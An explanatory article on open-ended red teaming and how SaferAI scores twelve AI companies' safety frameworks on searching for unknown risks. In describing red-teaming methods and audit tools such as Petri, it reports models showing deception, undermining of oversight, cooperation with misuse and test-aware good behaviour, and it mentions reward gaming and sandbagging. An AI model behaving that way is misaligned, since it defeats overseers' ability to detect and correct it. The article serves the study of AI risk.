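# Open-ended red teaming: the search for unknown risks in AI companies' safety frameworks

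## What open-ended red teaming means

Open-ended red teaming means probing an AI model for dangers that nobody has listed yet. In most safety testing, a company decides in advance which harms it is worried about, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and then checks whether its model could contribute to them. Open-ended red teamers are not limited to those harms, and they hope to find ones the company had not considered.

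The practice has become a topic of its own because of AI companies' safety frameworks. Since September 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have been publishing these policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from those models. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In a typical framework, the company names a few risk domains (broad categories of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks), sets a level of capability in each at which it would need stronger safeguards, and describes the safeguards and who decides about them.

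At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later, and twelve have published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the frameworks by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

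The Seoul pledge also mentions red teaming. In the copy kept by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories affirm current best practices, including red teaming for "severe and novel threats". But that sentence comes before the eight numbered commitments on managing risk, and the commitment to public transparency refers only to the numbered ones. On a plain reading, a company could keep its promise to search for novel threats without ever mentioning the search in its framework.

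SaferAI, a non-profit that rates the frameworks, first described good practice in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a scheme for AI developers based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. SaferAI then turned the scheme into 65 criteria and graded the twelve published frameworks against them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026) reports the results. Criterion 1.2 is titled "Identification of Unknown Risks (Open-ended red teaming)". SaferAI thus wrote both the scheme and the grading criteria, and Campos and Papadatos co-wrote both papers. The assessment discloses that SaferAI also helped one of the graded companies, G42, write its framework. This doesn't make SaferAI's definitions wrong, but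 it means that "open-ended red teaming", as used in the scoring, is largely one group's term, so the wording deserves a close reading.

### Red teaming and capability evaluations

Red teaming means having people or programs probe a system to bring out harmful behaviour or weaknesses. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* (Weedon, 2025) describes it as deliberately taking the viewpoint of an opponent or critic. A biologist on a red team might spend days talking to a model, posing as someone who wants to make a virus spread more easily and trying a new approach each time the model refuses.

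A capability evaluation is a preplanned test of whether a model can do a specified dangerous task. It might consist of several hundred multiple-choice questions on virology, or a set of hacking exercises scored by the share solved. Capability evaluations and red teaming are not sharply distinct. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats red teaming as one type of safety evaluation. Its *Issue Brief* on the subject distinguishes red teaming from other evaluations mainly by how adversarial it is. Elsewhere, the Forum contrasts benchmarks, which anyone can repeat and which usually run automatically, with red-team exercises, in which the tester reacts to what the model does.

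That last difference matters most for finding unknown risks. A capability evaluation measures only what its designers thought to test, while a red teamer who gets a strange reply can drop the plan and investigate. The Forum therefore considers red teaming useful both for identifying risks that developers can later measure more systematically and for exploring novel ones.

Most red teams are told which risks to test. For example, a team might be asked to find inventive ways to extract help with nerve agents. Stelling and colleagues call testing risk categories that the company fixed beforehand "structured red teaming", and contrast it with open-ended red teaming.

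### What may be new: a domain or a route

Campos and colleagues define open-ended red teaming as practices that aim to discover unforeseen risks and "do not restrict exploration to predefined risk categories". In their glossary, Stelling and colleagues broaden the aim to finding "previously unknown risks or risk pathways", and contrast this search with tests for predefined vulnerabilities.

The two wordings give different results when a company tells a team to look only at biology and the team finds a way the company had never considered for the model to contribute to a biological attack. Read strictly, the 2025 definition of scope would exclude this team's work, because biology is a predefined category. Yet the only example Campos and colleagues give of a discovery worth making is in biology. SaferAI resolves this in its later criteria by accepting a process that could find either a new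 risk domain or a new risk model within a domain the company already tracks.

A risk model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model's capability or behaviour could lead to a harm. One domain can include many risk models. Under biological weapons, for example, one might describe an untrained person who gets instructions from the AI model, and another a trained scientist who gets help with an experiment that keeps failing. Finding a new risk model means finding another way harm could happen within a domain already on the company's list, rather than adding a domain, so a company can list all the right domains and still be wrong about how harm could happen within them.

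Campos and colleagues use long context as their example. A model's context is the text it can take in at once, including the user's question and any attached documents. Early chat models could hold a few pages, and later ones can hold whole books. A company that wrote its biology risk model when contexts were short might have described these steps: the model picks up dangerous knowledge from its training data, a malicious user asks for it, the model supplies it, and the user takes it to a laboratory. The company's checks would then all depend on the first step. It would test what the model knows about pathogens without giving it any documents, and perhaps remove the most dangerous papers from the training data.

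With a longer context, the user can paste in a stack of technical papers and ask the model to reconcile their methods and fill in a step that one of them left out. The model then reads the dangerous material during inference (while it is running) instead of learning it in training. It still scores low on the quiz and its training data are as clean as before, but the company can no longer infer much about the danger from either fact. The domain and the final harm are unchanged, but the company has to redo its risk assessment because the step it put its checks on is no longer the only way for the model to get the dangerous material.

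This example explains well what a new risk model is, but it is less convincing as an argument for red teaming. Campos and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not as something a red team found. The developer also chooses the context length, so someone could have worked out the consequence before any testing. The harder cases are presumably those where the relevant property appears without anyone choosing it. Stelling and colleagues mention one candidate, evidence of instrumental reasoning, where a model works out intermediate steps that would serve some goal of its own, such as avoiding oversight. Finding such evidence would probably force a company to revise several risk models across domains at once.

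### Unknown to whom?

In a safety framework, an unknown risk is a domain, or a path to harm within a known domain, that the company has not yet identified. The term covers both dangers that researchers have described in print but the company has not taken up, and dangers that nobody has described.

Harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives people to their detriment, belongs to the first situation. SaferAI expects any chatbot's framework to cover it, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the loss of human control over AI systems, including AI that does AI research autonomously. Of the twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind covered all four domains, and most of the others did not explain what they had left out. Developers can fill these gaps by reading the literature, without a red team. Campos and colleagues make this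 a separate step in their scheme. They say developers should work through published catalogues of AI risks and leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. SaferAI likewise grades gaps in the list of known risks under criteria other than 1.2.

A company may also know about a risk and choose not to track it. Cohere, a developer of language models, names radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication in its framework but sets them aside because it considers the research behind them methodologically immature. Whether or not that decision was sound, Cohere already knew about these risks and did not need an open-ended search to find them.

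The boundary between known and unknown risks is not sharp, because writers on AI risk have speculated so widely that someone has described almost every risk in general terms. "Loss of control" alone would cover many surprises. If a vague mention made a risk known, hardly any unknown risks would be left to find. It is more useful to count a risk as known only if an existing description was specific enough for the company to know what to look for.

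### Freedom of method and freedom of scope

Red teamers differ in both how they search and what they search for, and people easily confuse the two. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes manual, automated and mixed methods, and the company hopes more powerful AI will find model mistakes on a larger scale. In an automated exercise, one model might write thousands of attacks on another, and developers might reward the attacking model for variety as well as success.

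Such a search can be very free in its methods, but its scope is usually limited to harms the developers have already listed. That list is built into whatever decides which attacks succeeded, often another program that reads the target's replies. If the developers set this program to recognise instructions for making weapons, it checks every reply only for those. A reply that is alarming in some other way counts as a failed attack, and the system discards it.

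Human red teams can have the same problem. A team told to find as many ways as possible of extracting one nerve-agent recipe can use any technique, but it will discover a new risk only by luck. If the company instead asks how its model might help with a chemical attack in ways that its risk models leave out, the team is still limited to chemistry but can look for new routes to harm, which is what SaferAI's criterion describes. Automated red teaming can also be open-ended. Developers could have a program flag anything that looks unusual for a person to review, though much of what that person read would be harmless.

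### Four cases at the boundary

If a new jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a model past its refusals, gets the model to help with a danger already on the company's list, it exposes a weakness in a safeguard rather than a new risk. Campos and colleagues put jailbreaks in a different part of their scheme, where they use the jailbreaks' success rate to measure how well the company's protections are holding. In August 2025 Weedon described a contest in which OpenAI offered a prize pool of $500,000 to people who found "novel" vulnerabilities in two models that it had released for anyone to download. A vulnerability can be novel without exposing a risk missing from the list, so whether such a contest counts as open-ended depends on what the organisers let entrants submit and what the judges reward.

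The long-context case fits the definition if someone was looking for routes the company had missed, even though biology is a very familiar domain. The company learns that a step in its reasoning about biology no longer holds.

Most people who hear the term think of a behaviour that fits no listed domain, which seems to be the simplest case. Before that behaviour counts as a new risk domain, someone has to check that it leads to harm, since models do plenty of odd things that hurt nobody. For a safety framework, the harm has to be severe. Someone also has to check whether the literature already describes the risk. If a company tracks only weapons and cyberattacks, and its red team reports that the model manipulates people, the team has done its job, but the company could have found that gap in its list by reading existing research.

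The last case is an accidental discovery during a planned evaluation. For example, an engineer scoring hacking exercises sees the model do something alarming and unrelated to the exercise. This is not open-ended red teaming, because nobody had set out to find such a thing and both definitions depend on the aim. The discovery may still be as important as anything a red team could find, and it may well be an unknown risk in the full sense. Campos and colleagues expect some risks to come to light "serendipitously", but they discuss this under company culture, as a reason to make it safe for employees to speak up. If the company had told its evaluators to record every anomaly, and had given someone the time and access to pursue them, that pursuit would count as open-ended red teaming, even if the first sighting was luck.

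## How the search is done and what it has found

### The prescribed procedure

Campos and colleagues want both the developer's staff and outside testers to take part in an open-ended search. They ask for a systematic method of exploring the system and for testers who have the expertise to recognise a hazard and enough resources, time and access to the model. The developer should also promise not to interfere with or suppress outside testers' findings, because outsiders may notice risks that employees have overlooked.

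Developers can do most of the other work in Campos and colleagues' scheme before the final training run, including reading the literature, writing risk models and setting thresholds. Open-ended red teaming has to wait until there is a model to probe, so they put it in the training phase. This is awkward because they also want developers to do their risk work early, before release deadlines create pressure to compromise.

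They describe the method only briefly, and don't say how many testers or hours would be enough or what would make an exploration systematic. They point to OpenAI's published account of how it tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles speech and images as well as text, as a good foundation.

### An invented finding, followed through

If the search finds a new risk that looks severe, Campos and colleagues call for further analysis. They suggest several rounds of triage, each more thorough than the last, so that only findings that pass the earlier rounds get the most laborious analysis. They leave the details of each round to the developer. The following invented example shows how the rounds might work.

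A tester sets up a model to manage home batteries by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. She runs forty copies, each managing a different household's battery, and notices that nearly all of them sell in the same second. The company's list of risk domains doesn't cover this. If energy companies let the same model control millions of batteries, a simultaneous sale might destabilise a power grid.

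A colleague first checks whether the event happens again, using fresh copies, different household data and reworded instructions. If it does, the team draws a fishbone diagram, which Campos and colleagues recommend in early triage for finding and sorting the possible causes of an event. The event goes at the head of the fish, and the spine runs back from it. Each rib is a category of cause, with specific causes branching off it.

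In the fishbone diagram for this finding, the team writes "copies sell at the same moment" at the head and a possible cause on each rib. Under model, identical copies may reason identically. Under instructions, every copy got the same daily schedule. Under tools, all the copies read a price feed that updates once a minute. Under test environment, the simulated market has a single price where a real one might have many. The diagram gives the team a list of things to change one at a time, but it doesn't establish which cause is right. If staggering the price feed makes the behaviour disappear, the feed was probably the cause, and the team can check whether real installations would share one. If the copies still sell together, the cause is more likely to lie in the model, and the team escalates the finding for a full review.

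The full review produces a risk model, in which the team writes out the steps from the behaviour to the harm: energy companies adopt the AI model, enough batteries in one region come under its control, a common signal arrives, the copies sell together, the grid's reserves fail to absorb the surge, and the power goes out. Campos and colleagues want measurable steps, so that experts can estimate how likely each one is. They borrow two tools from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree works forward from the simultaneous sale and branches according to whether the reserves cope. A fault tree works backward from the blackout to its possible causes. This might lead the team to car chargers, which nobody had tested.

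The company then adds the risk to its risk register, a running list that gives each risk a named owner, an estimated level before and after safeguards, and an action plan. The owner also needs numbers to watch, which might include the share of copies that sell within the same second in a standard test and the share that still do so after engineers add random delays. If the company can't get the second number low enough, Campos and colleagues say it should pause development. The company runs the standard test on later models from the start, so it now uses a capability evaluation to check for a risk it first found through open-ended red teaming.

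### Crowdworkers and specialists

Anthropic ran a large red-teaming exercise with very open instructions before any company had published a safety framework. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. The researchers offered a few example topics but didn't define "harmful". At each turn the participant saw two replies and picked the worse one. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks.

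The researchers then mapped the conversations by similarity and labelled the clusters by hand. Many were predictable, such as attempts to get offensive remarks, but there was also a small cluster about animal abuse and another of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation. When reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks using 20 topic tags, they chose "Other" so often that Ganguli and colleagues doubted any fixed set of tags would be comprehensive. The open instructions therefore brought in attacks that didn't fit the list, but these mostly involved familiar kinds of bad content, much less severe than the harms in a safety framework.

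The researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, even though the models were trained partly on Python. Anthropic staff found through informal probing that one model would produce harmful text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. This type of attack was also missing from the released dataset of almost 39,000 attempts.

Part of the explanation may be that about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them, who earned more by finishing faster, filled in the same template repeatedly. The attackers and three reviewers also disagreed about which attacks had worked. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.32 when they rated success in five grades, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the grades to yes or no. Ganguli and colleagues also suspected that some participants couldn't judge their own results, since it takes some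 knowledge of chemistry to tell whether a recipe for a drug would work.

In October 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft instead brought together more than 20 of its own specialists from fields including law, policy, engineering and security. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* describes their task as finding as many risks and failure modes as possible in the raw model, to which Microsoft had added no safeguards. The group also gave a few national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them afterwards.

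More than 50 specialists then tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's first product to use GPT-4, in weekly rounds before its release. Their testing was more targeted, and they had a list of risks from the first exercise, but they still found new ones. The first group may have missed these risks, or the product may have introduced them, since many risks depend on how people use a model. The Forum doesn't name the new risks, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were or whether anyone had described them before.

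OpenAI had 41 outside experts test GPT-4, starting from a guess about which areas were most dangerous and adjusting as results came in. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this work as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". One discovery was that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string that a person can't easily read. OpenAI then tested whether one model could encrypt or compress a passage and another could recover it. The encoding ability was a new capability with a possible path to harm, which is roughly the kind of finding an early triage stage should receive.

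### GPT-4o and the copied voice

OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers examine GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The testers came from 29 countries and spoke a total of 45 languages. They worked in four phases. In the first, ten people tested an unfinished version that took in and produced only text and audio. In the second, 30 people tested a version with early safeguards. The third and fourth phases had 65 testers each, and the fourth used the real iPhone app, with live conversation and video.

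OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, assess new risks and try to break the safeguards. These instructions were broad, but the testers also covered a long list of categories, including disinformation, privacy, bias, fraud and impersonation. The exercise therefore combined open-ended and structured red teaming.

Its best-known discovery was that GPT-4o would, on rare occasions, unintentionally start imitating the user's voice. OpenAI already knew from Voice Engine, its earlier speech generator, that criminals could use synthetic voices for fraud, but here nobody had asked the model to copy anyone. By the standard that SaferAI accepts, this looks like a new route within a known domain, though the harm was modest. OpenAI later discussed it partly as a user experience problem.

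OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices and built a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice as the model speaks and stops the output if it departs from the preset. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about one in twenty of its alarms was false. The tests used deviations OpenAI had thought to collect, including clips where the model had copied a voice from the prompt. They are good evidence that OpenAI dealt with voice copying, but they can't show whether the model has other vocal behavior that nobody noticed.

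### Choosing testers and using what they find

Who joins a red team depends largely on what the company already worries about. At OpenAI, staff first decide which areas matter most, based on early test results, expected abilities and past problems, and then look for suitable people. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, the company prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias.

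This is sensible for testing known dangers well, but it also limits the search before testing begins. In the invented battery case, a team of virologists and hackers might never have tried running a power grid. Ahmad and colleagues partly address this by letting outside testers widen the scope after they join. Members of the GPT-4o team also listed a broad range of fields, including anthropology, economics and steganography (hiding messages inside other material).

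An early version of a model without safeguards is useful for open-ended discovery because refusals don't hide what the model can do, but the results may be out of date by the time the company releases the model. Testing the finished product shows what users will encounter. Testers also explore more freely in an ordinary chat window than in a data-labelling tool that steers them through set tasks.

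Ahmad and colleagues say that testers doing exploratory work often get open-ended instructions and can test the model as they choose. Anthropic did the opposite in 2023, when biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing a model for threats they had defined with the company beforehand. They probably learned far more about biological risks than testers with open-ended instructions would have, but they weren't looking for other kinds of risk.

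OpenAI's testers usually record the prompt, the reply, a category, a risk rating and their reasons. Staff then check whether an existing company policy covers the example. If none does, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. This triage sorts findings by policy, whereas Campos and colleagues would also have the company work out a finding's causes and how it could result in harm. An odd reply that breaks no rule could easily be overlooked at this stage unless someone asks what it might lead to.

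Companies turn useful findings into tests they can repeat. Open-ended red teaming of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI took the testers' prompts, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used the larger set to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. This gets more use out of an expensive exercise, which matters because a red team's results describe one version of a model and become outdated when the model changes. Ahmad and colleagues expect the work to get harder because, as models become more expert, testers will need to know more to tell whether an answer is dangerous.

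OpenAI tried to reach many more people with its 2025 contest for novel vulnerabilities. But according to Weedon, the company also named the types it was interested in: gaming of rewards, strategic deception, deliberate underperformance in tests, misuse of tools and manipulation of the model's written reasoning. She points out that it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about, which makes it hard for outsiders to say what would have been new.

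### Automated searches

A program can try far more prompts than a person. Google DeepMind had one language model write around 500,000 opening questions for another, Gopher, while a scoring program looked for harmful replies. The questions varied a great deal, but the search covered a fixed set of harms, including offensive language, leaked data and bias against groups. The Frontier Model Forum presents this approach as a complement to human testers, whose results vary with their creativity. However, OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. It responded by rewarding variety, which produces more ways of getting a model to give the same forbidden advice.

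Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) did away with the list of topics in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One model, the "scientist", invents a task and writes code to score it, and a second, the "subject", attempts it. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and has to propose something different. It then compares each proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The method records tasks the subject consistently solves as capabilities and those it consistently fails as failure modes.

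With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about ten cents per task. The model solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but sometimes failed to do three sums in a row. Human raters considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less on very difficult tasks, and the automatic scores were slightly too high.

This is probably the most open-ended of the automated methods here, but the researchers were looking for abilities and failures in general, and the examples they highlight are puzzles rather than dangers. "New" also meant different from earlier tasks in the same run. To find unknown risks, a company would have to compare the results with its risk register and have someone work out which abilities could lead to severe harm.

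The experiment also shows how much the results depend on the model doing the searching. When Lu and colleagues replaced the scientist with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, many of them stranger and more interdisciplinary than before. Some of the increase may have come from more lenient filtering, since the scientist also decides which tasks count as new, but Sonnet did reach areas that GPT-4o had not explored. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as scientist had produced similar collections, so consistent results did not show that the search was complete. Even after 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new.

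Current work on harmful behaviour often uses Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic (*Petri*, 2025). A researcher writes a "seed instruction" describing what to investigate, such as whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer. An auditor model then invents a situation and simulates the user and any software tools, while the model being tested responds. The auditor can normally rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

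Anthropic tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, and it brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, cooperation with misuse and whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative. All 14 had problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025). This is not very surprising, because the auditor was meant to provoke them. The situations were open-ended, but researchers had written the seeds and chosen what the judge would score. Petri therefore seems better suited to finding new circumstances in which a model misbehaves than kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named.

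Petri's score for "unprompted bizarre" conduct is a partial exception, because nobody has to know in advance what the strange behaviour will be. It could therefore keep replies that a narrower judge would discard. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours, used this score together with Petri's score for "concerning" conduct. The researchers ran 106 standard seeds three times on each model and kept the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores. In a later project, Anthropic's researchers also moved away from starting with a named behaviour. They imagined workplaces where an AI agent's failure could plausibly do harm, and used Petri to explore what happened there. The search still depended on which workplaces they imagined.

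*Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which covers work where researchers gave auditors transcripts, reports that different background material can also change what an auditor finds. A company that runs Petri once and sees nothing alarming has therefore learned only what one auditor found with one set of instructions.

The target may also notice that the situation is artificial and behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios, for a total of 181. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), researchers tried to go further by using more computation during the audit and by placing the target in the kind of software that surrounds a model in real use. To simplify measurement, they stopped the auditor from rewinding and limited it to 30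 turns. They also dropped 32 of the 181 scenarios, some because they needed rewinding, and drew 50 of the remaining 149 at random for their main experiments. These choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but an auditor looking for unknown risks would benefit from being able to go back and follow up a strange reply.

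## SaferAI's criterion and the companies' scores

Companies described most of these exercises in research papers, system cards and blog posts. SaferAI gives them credit only if they also promise such work in their safety frameworks, because Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks alone. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything the companies had published. The group narrowed its scope because a framework commits a company to keep doing something, while a system card may only describe what the company did for one model. It also wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot.

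### How the grading works

SaferAI sorted its 65 criteria into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each group makes up a quarter of a company's total score. Within the groups, SaferAI weighted the criteria by how important it thinks they are for managing risk.

The scale has seven steps from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the practice, 10% if it acknowledges the practice with almost no detail, and 25% if there is some evidence that the company has started planning. It gets 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% if the gaps are minor. SaferAI gives 90% to excellent answers and 100% to exemplary ones. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Where a criterion has several parts, SaferAI grades each part and takes a weighted average, so some scores fall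 between the steps.

One researcher gave the initial scores for criterion 1.2 and all the other criteria except those on governance, which a colleague scored. Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores to check that the reasons were sound and the grading was consistent across companies. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of explanation for a little over 100 pages of frameworks. The explanations include the passages behind each score, so readers can see where they disagree with the scoring.

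### What a company has to promise

Internal work counts for 70% of the score on criterion 1.2, and work by third parties counts for 30%. To do well on the internal part, a company has to commit to a pre-deployment process dedicated to finding unknown risks, including new routes to harm within known domains. It also has to say how much time, money and access to the model its open-ended red team gets and what expertise the team needs, and explain why the resources and expertise are adequate. The same requirements apply to the third-party work.

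Suppose a company wrote that, before each release, fifteen employees would spend four weeks exploring a version of the model without safeguards, looking for harms missing from the risk register. That would probably satisfy the first requirement. The company would still have to argue that fifteen people and four weeks were enough, and that its mix of specialists, such as chemists, economists and power engineers, was right. This is harder because SaferAI sets no minimum.

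A company that hired an excellent outside team and did nothing itself could score no more than 30%. For some other criteria, SaferAI lets strong external work make up for weak internal work, but here it uses the weighted average.

It is less clear whether the search has to be red teaming. The criterion's title suggests so, and SaferAI asks about the resources of an "open-ended red team". But Stelling and colleagues also say that a search for novel risks could range from a literature review to more structured processes, and they criticize companies for offering no alternatives. A company with another serious method would presumably get partial credit.

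### The twelve scores

The table gives the scores from the March 2026 revision of the assessment, along with each company's total across all 65 criteria.

| Company | Framework | Internal | Third party | Criterion 1.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 10% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 10% | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 10% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
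| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
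| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Stelling and colleagues specify which version of the framework they judged for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The framework names and OpenAI's version number come from METR's list, which gives no version for the other eight frameworks. Anthropic's score of zero applies to version 2.2 of its policy, because version 3 was published in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished grading.

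G42 and NVIDIA each scored 7% on the criterion because they earned 10% on the part worth 70% and nothing on the part worth 30% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 0% = 7%). Amazon earned 10% on both parts, so it scored 10% on the criterion.

The paper isn't consistent about these numbers. In their discussion, Stelling and colleagues write that eight companies score 0% and the rest 10%, which would put four companies at 10%. But their detailed table has nine zeros, and in the results they name only Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA as having any relevant wording. They may have rounded the two 7% scores up, but that doesn't account for a fourth company. The table is probably more reliable, since its figures follow from the scores for each part.

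### Why three companies scored above zero

Amazon scored 10% for one passage, which calls the experts in its network of internal and external red teamers "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Stelling and colleagues don't read this as a commitment to look for new risks, but they give Amazon some credit for recognising that a red team can find something new. Because the network includes both employees and outsiders, Amazon received 10% on each part for the same passage.

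Even that may be too generous to Amazon. It uses "critical capabilities" for abilities that could cause severe harm in three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. Its red teamers are specialists in the related risks, so the passage could describe only people checking how close a model has come to a danger that Amazon has already named. But specialists are well placed to notice new routes to harm in their own field, and SaferAI accepts new routes of that kind.

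G42 likewise indicates that red teaming may reveal novel risks, though SaferAI credits it only for internal work. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so it is a little surprising that G42 makes no firmer promise. NVIDIA got its 10% for saying that it may test for "emerging risks". This is weak evidence of an open-ended search, since an emerging risk can be a well-known one that is getting worse.

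### Why Anthropic, OpenAI and the rest scored zero

Anthropic has the highest total score of the twelve companies but scores zero on criterion 1.2. According to SaferAI's summary, Anthropic has no process for identifying novel risks and gives no evidence that its method for identifying risks is likely to be adequate. For models that need comprehensive testing, Anthropic promises to make a compelling case that it has mapped "the most likely and consequential threat models". Doing that well might involve finding new routes to harm, but SaferAI considers the promise under risk modelling instead.

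Stelling and colleagues regard Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowdworkers as open-ended red teaming, but it didn't raise the company's score because outsiders can't tell from the current framework whether such work continues.

OpenAI made the kind of commitment SaferAI is looking for in an earlier "Beta" version of its Preparedness Framework. It described a "dedicated workstream" for identifying and adding new categories of risk, and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI later removed this emphasis on what it called "unknown unknowns". SaferAI says the company would have scored higher on risk identification if it had kept that emphasis.

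The version of OpenAI's framework that SaferAI graded includes criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria are useful once someone has brought a risk to OpenAI's attention, but they don't commit anyone to look for one. This may be why OpenAI scores 63% for classifying known risks, the highest of the twelve companies, but 0% for unknown ones.

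Stelling and colleagues found no explicit intention at any of the twelve companies to discover risk categories or routes to harm that the company had not already identified. Google DeepMind covers all the domains SaferAI expects, but it gets no credit for that under this criterion.

### What the criterion is worth

Criterion 1.2 makes up 20% of the risk identification score, which makes up 25% of the total, so a company that went from zero to full marks on it would gain 5 points out of 100. Amazon's 10% adds half a point to its total, and the 7% scores of G42 and NVIDIA add about a third of a point each.

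The median total is 18%. Microsoft has exactly that, with a zero on criterion 1.2, so full marks would take it to 23%. If SaferAI dropped the criterion and rescaled the others to fill the gap, Microsoft would rise only to about 19%. The low totals therefore have little to do with open-ended red teaming, and companies lose most of their points elsewhere. (The totals used here are those in the paper's summary. The detailed table gives several companies one point more.)

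Full marks on criterion 1.2 would have a much larger effect on the risk identification score, adding 20 points. Microsoft, Naver and Cohere are tied for last place at 7%, and any of them could overtake Anthropic, at 26%, by fully meeting this criterion.

SaferAI also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the top-scoring company on each criterion. For risk identification the ceiling is 47%. Copying would help little with unknown risks, where the highest score is Amazon's 10%. If one company had earned full marks on that criterion, the ceiling would be about 65%.

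### Putting discoveries to use

SaferAI separately grades how companies use the results of red teaming. Under criterion 1.3.2.2, a new risk found through open-ended red teaming or any other evaluation should trigger further risk modelling. NVIDIA scored 10% and the other eleven companies 0%.

Amazon says its red teamers help it "identify and implement appropriate mitigations", so it intends to act on what they find. SaferAI gave Amazon no credit on this criterion because Amazon doesn't say that anyone will use the findings to update its risk models. In the invented battery case, a company with the same gap might add random delays to the household batteries without asking whether car chargers could cause the same blackout, so it would fix the problem its tester found but might miss a related one.

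Criterion 3.2.4 is about novel risks after deployment. Half of the score is for a structured process to find new domains or routes to harm, and half is for a way to add them to the risk models. Meta scores highest, at 75%. G42 and Cohere score 25% each, and no other company scores more than 18%.

Meta describes periodic workshops and threat-modelling exercises with experts. It is open to adding "entirely new risk domains" and commits to designing new tests for threats the experts identify. SaferAI still finds the plan sparse, because Meta doesn't say how often the exercises take place and allows their format to vary. The process for adding risks also starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end, so a model that could do most of the work but needed a person for one step might not trigger it.

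The paper again gives conflicting scores for the half of the criterion that covers finding new risks. Meta has 75% in the detailed table and 50% in the text. With the lower figure, its score for the whole criterion would be about 63%, still the highest. xAI, which plans to monitor how people use its deployed models, has 25% in the table and 10% in the text.

Meta leads here but has a zero on criterion 1.2, even though its workshops are meant to find risks that it hasn't foreseen. This is presumably because criterion 1.2 requires the search to happen before deployment. Experts in a workshop may also be imagining what a model could do without probing one, which can be a good way to find new risks but isn't red teaming.

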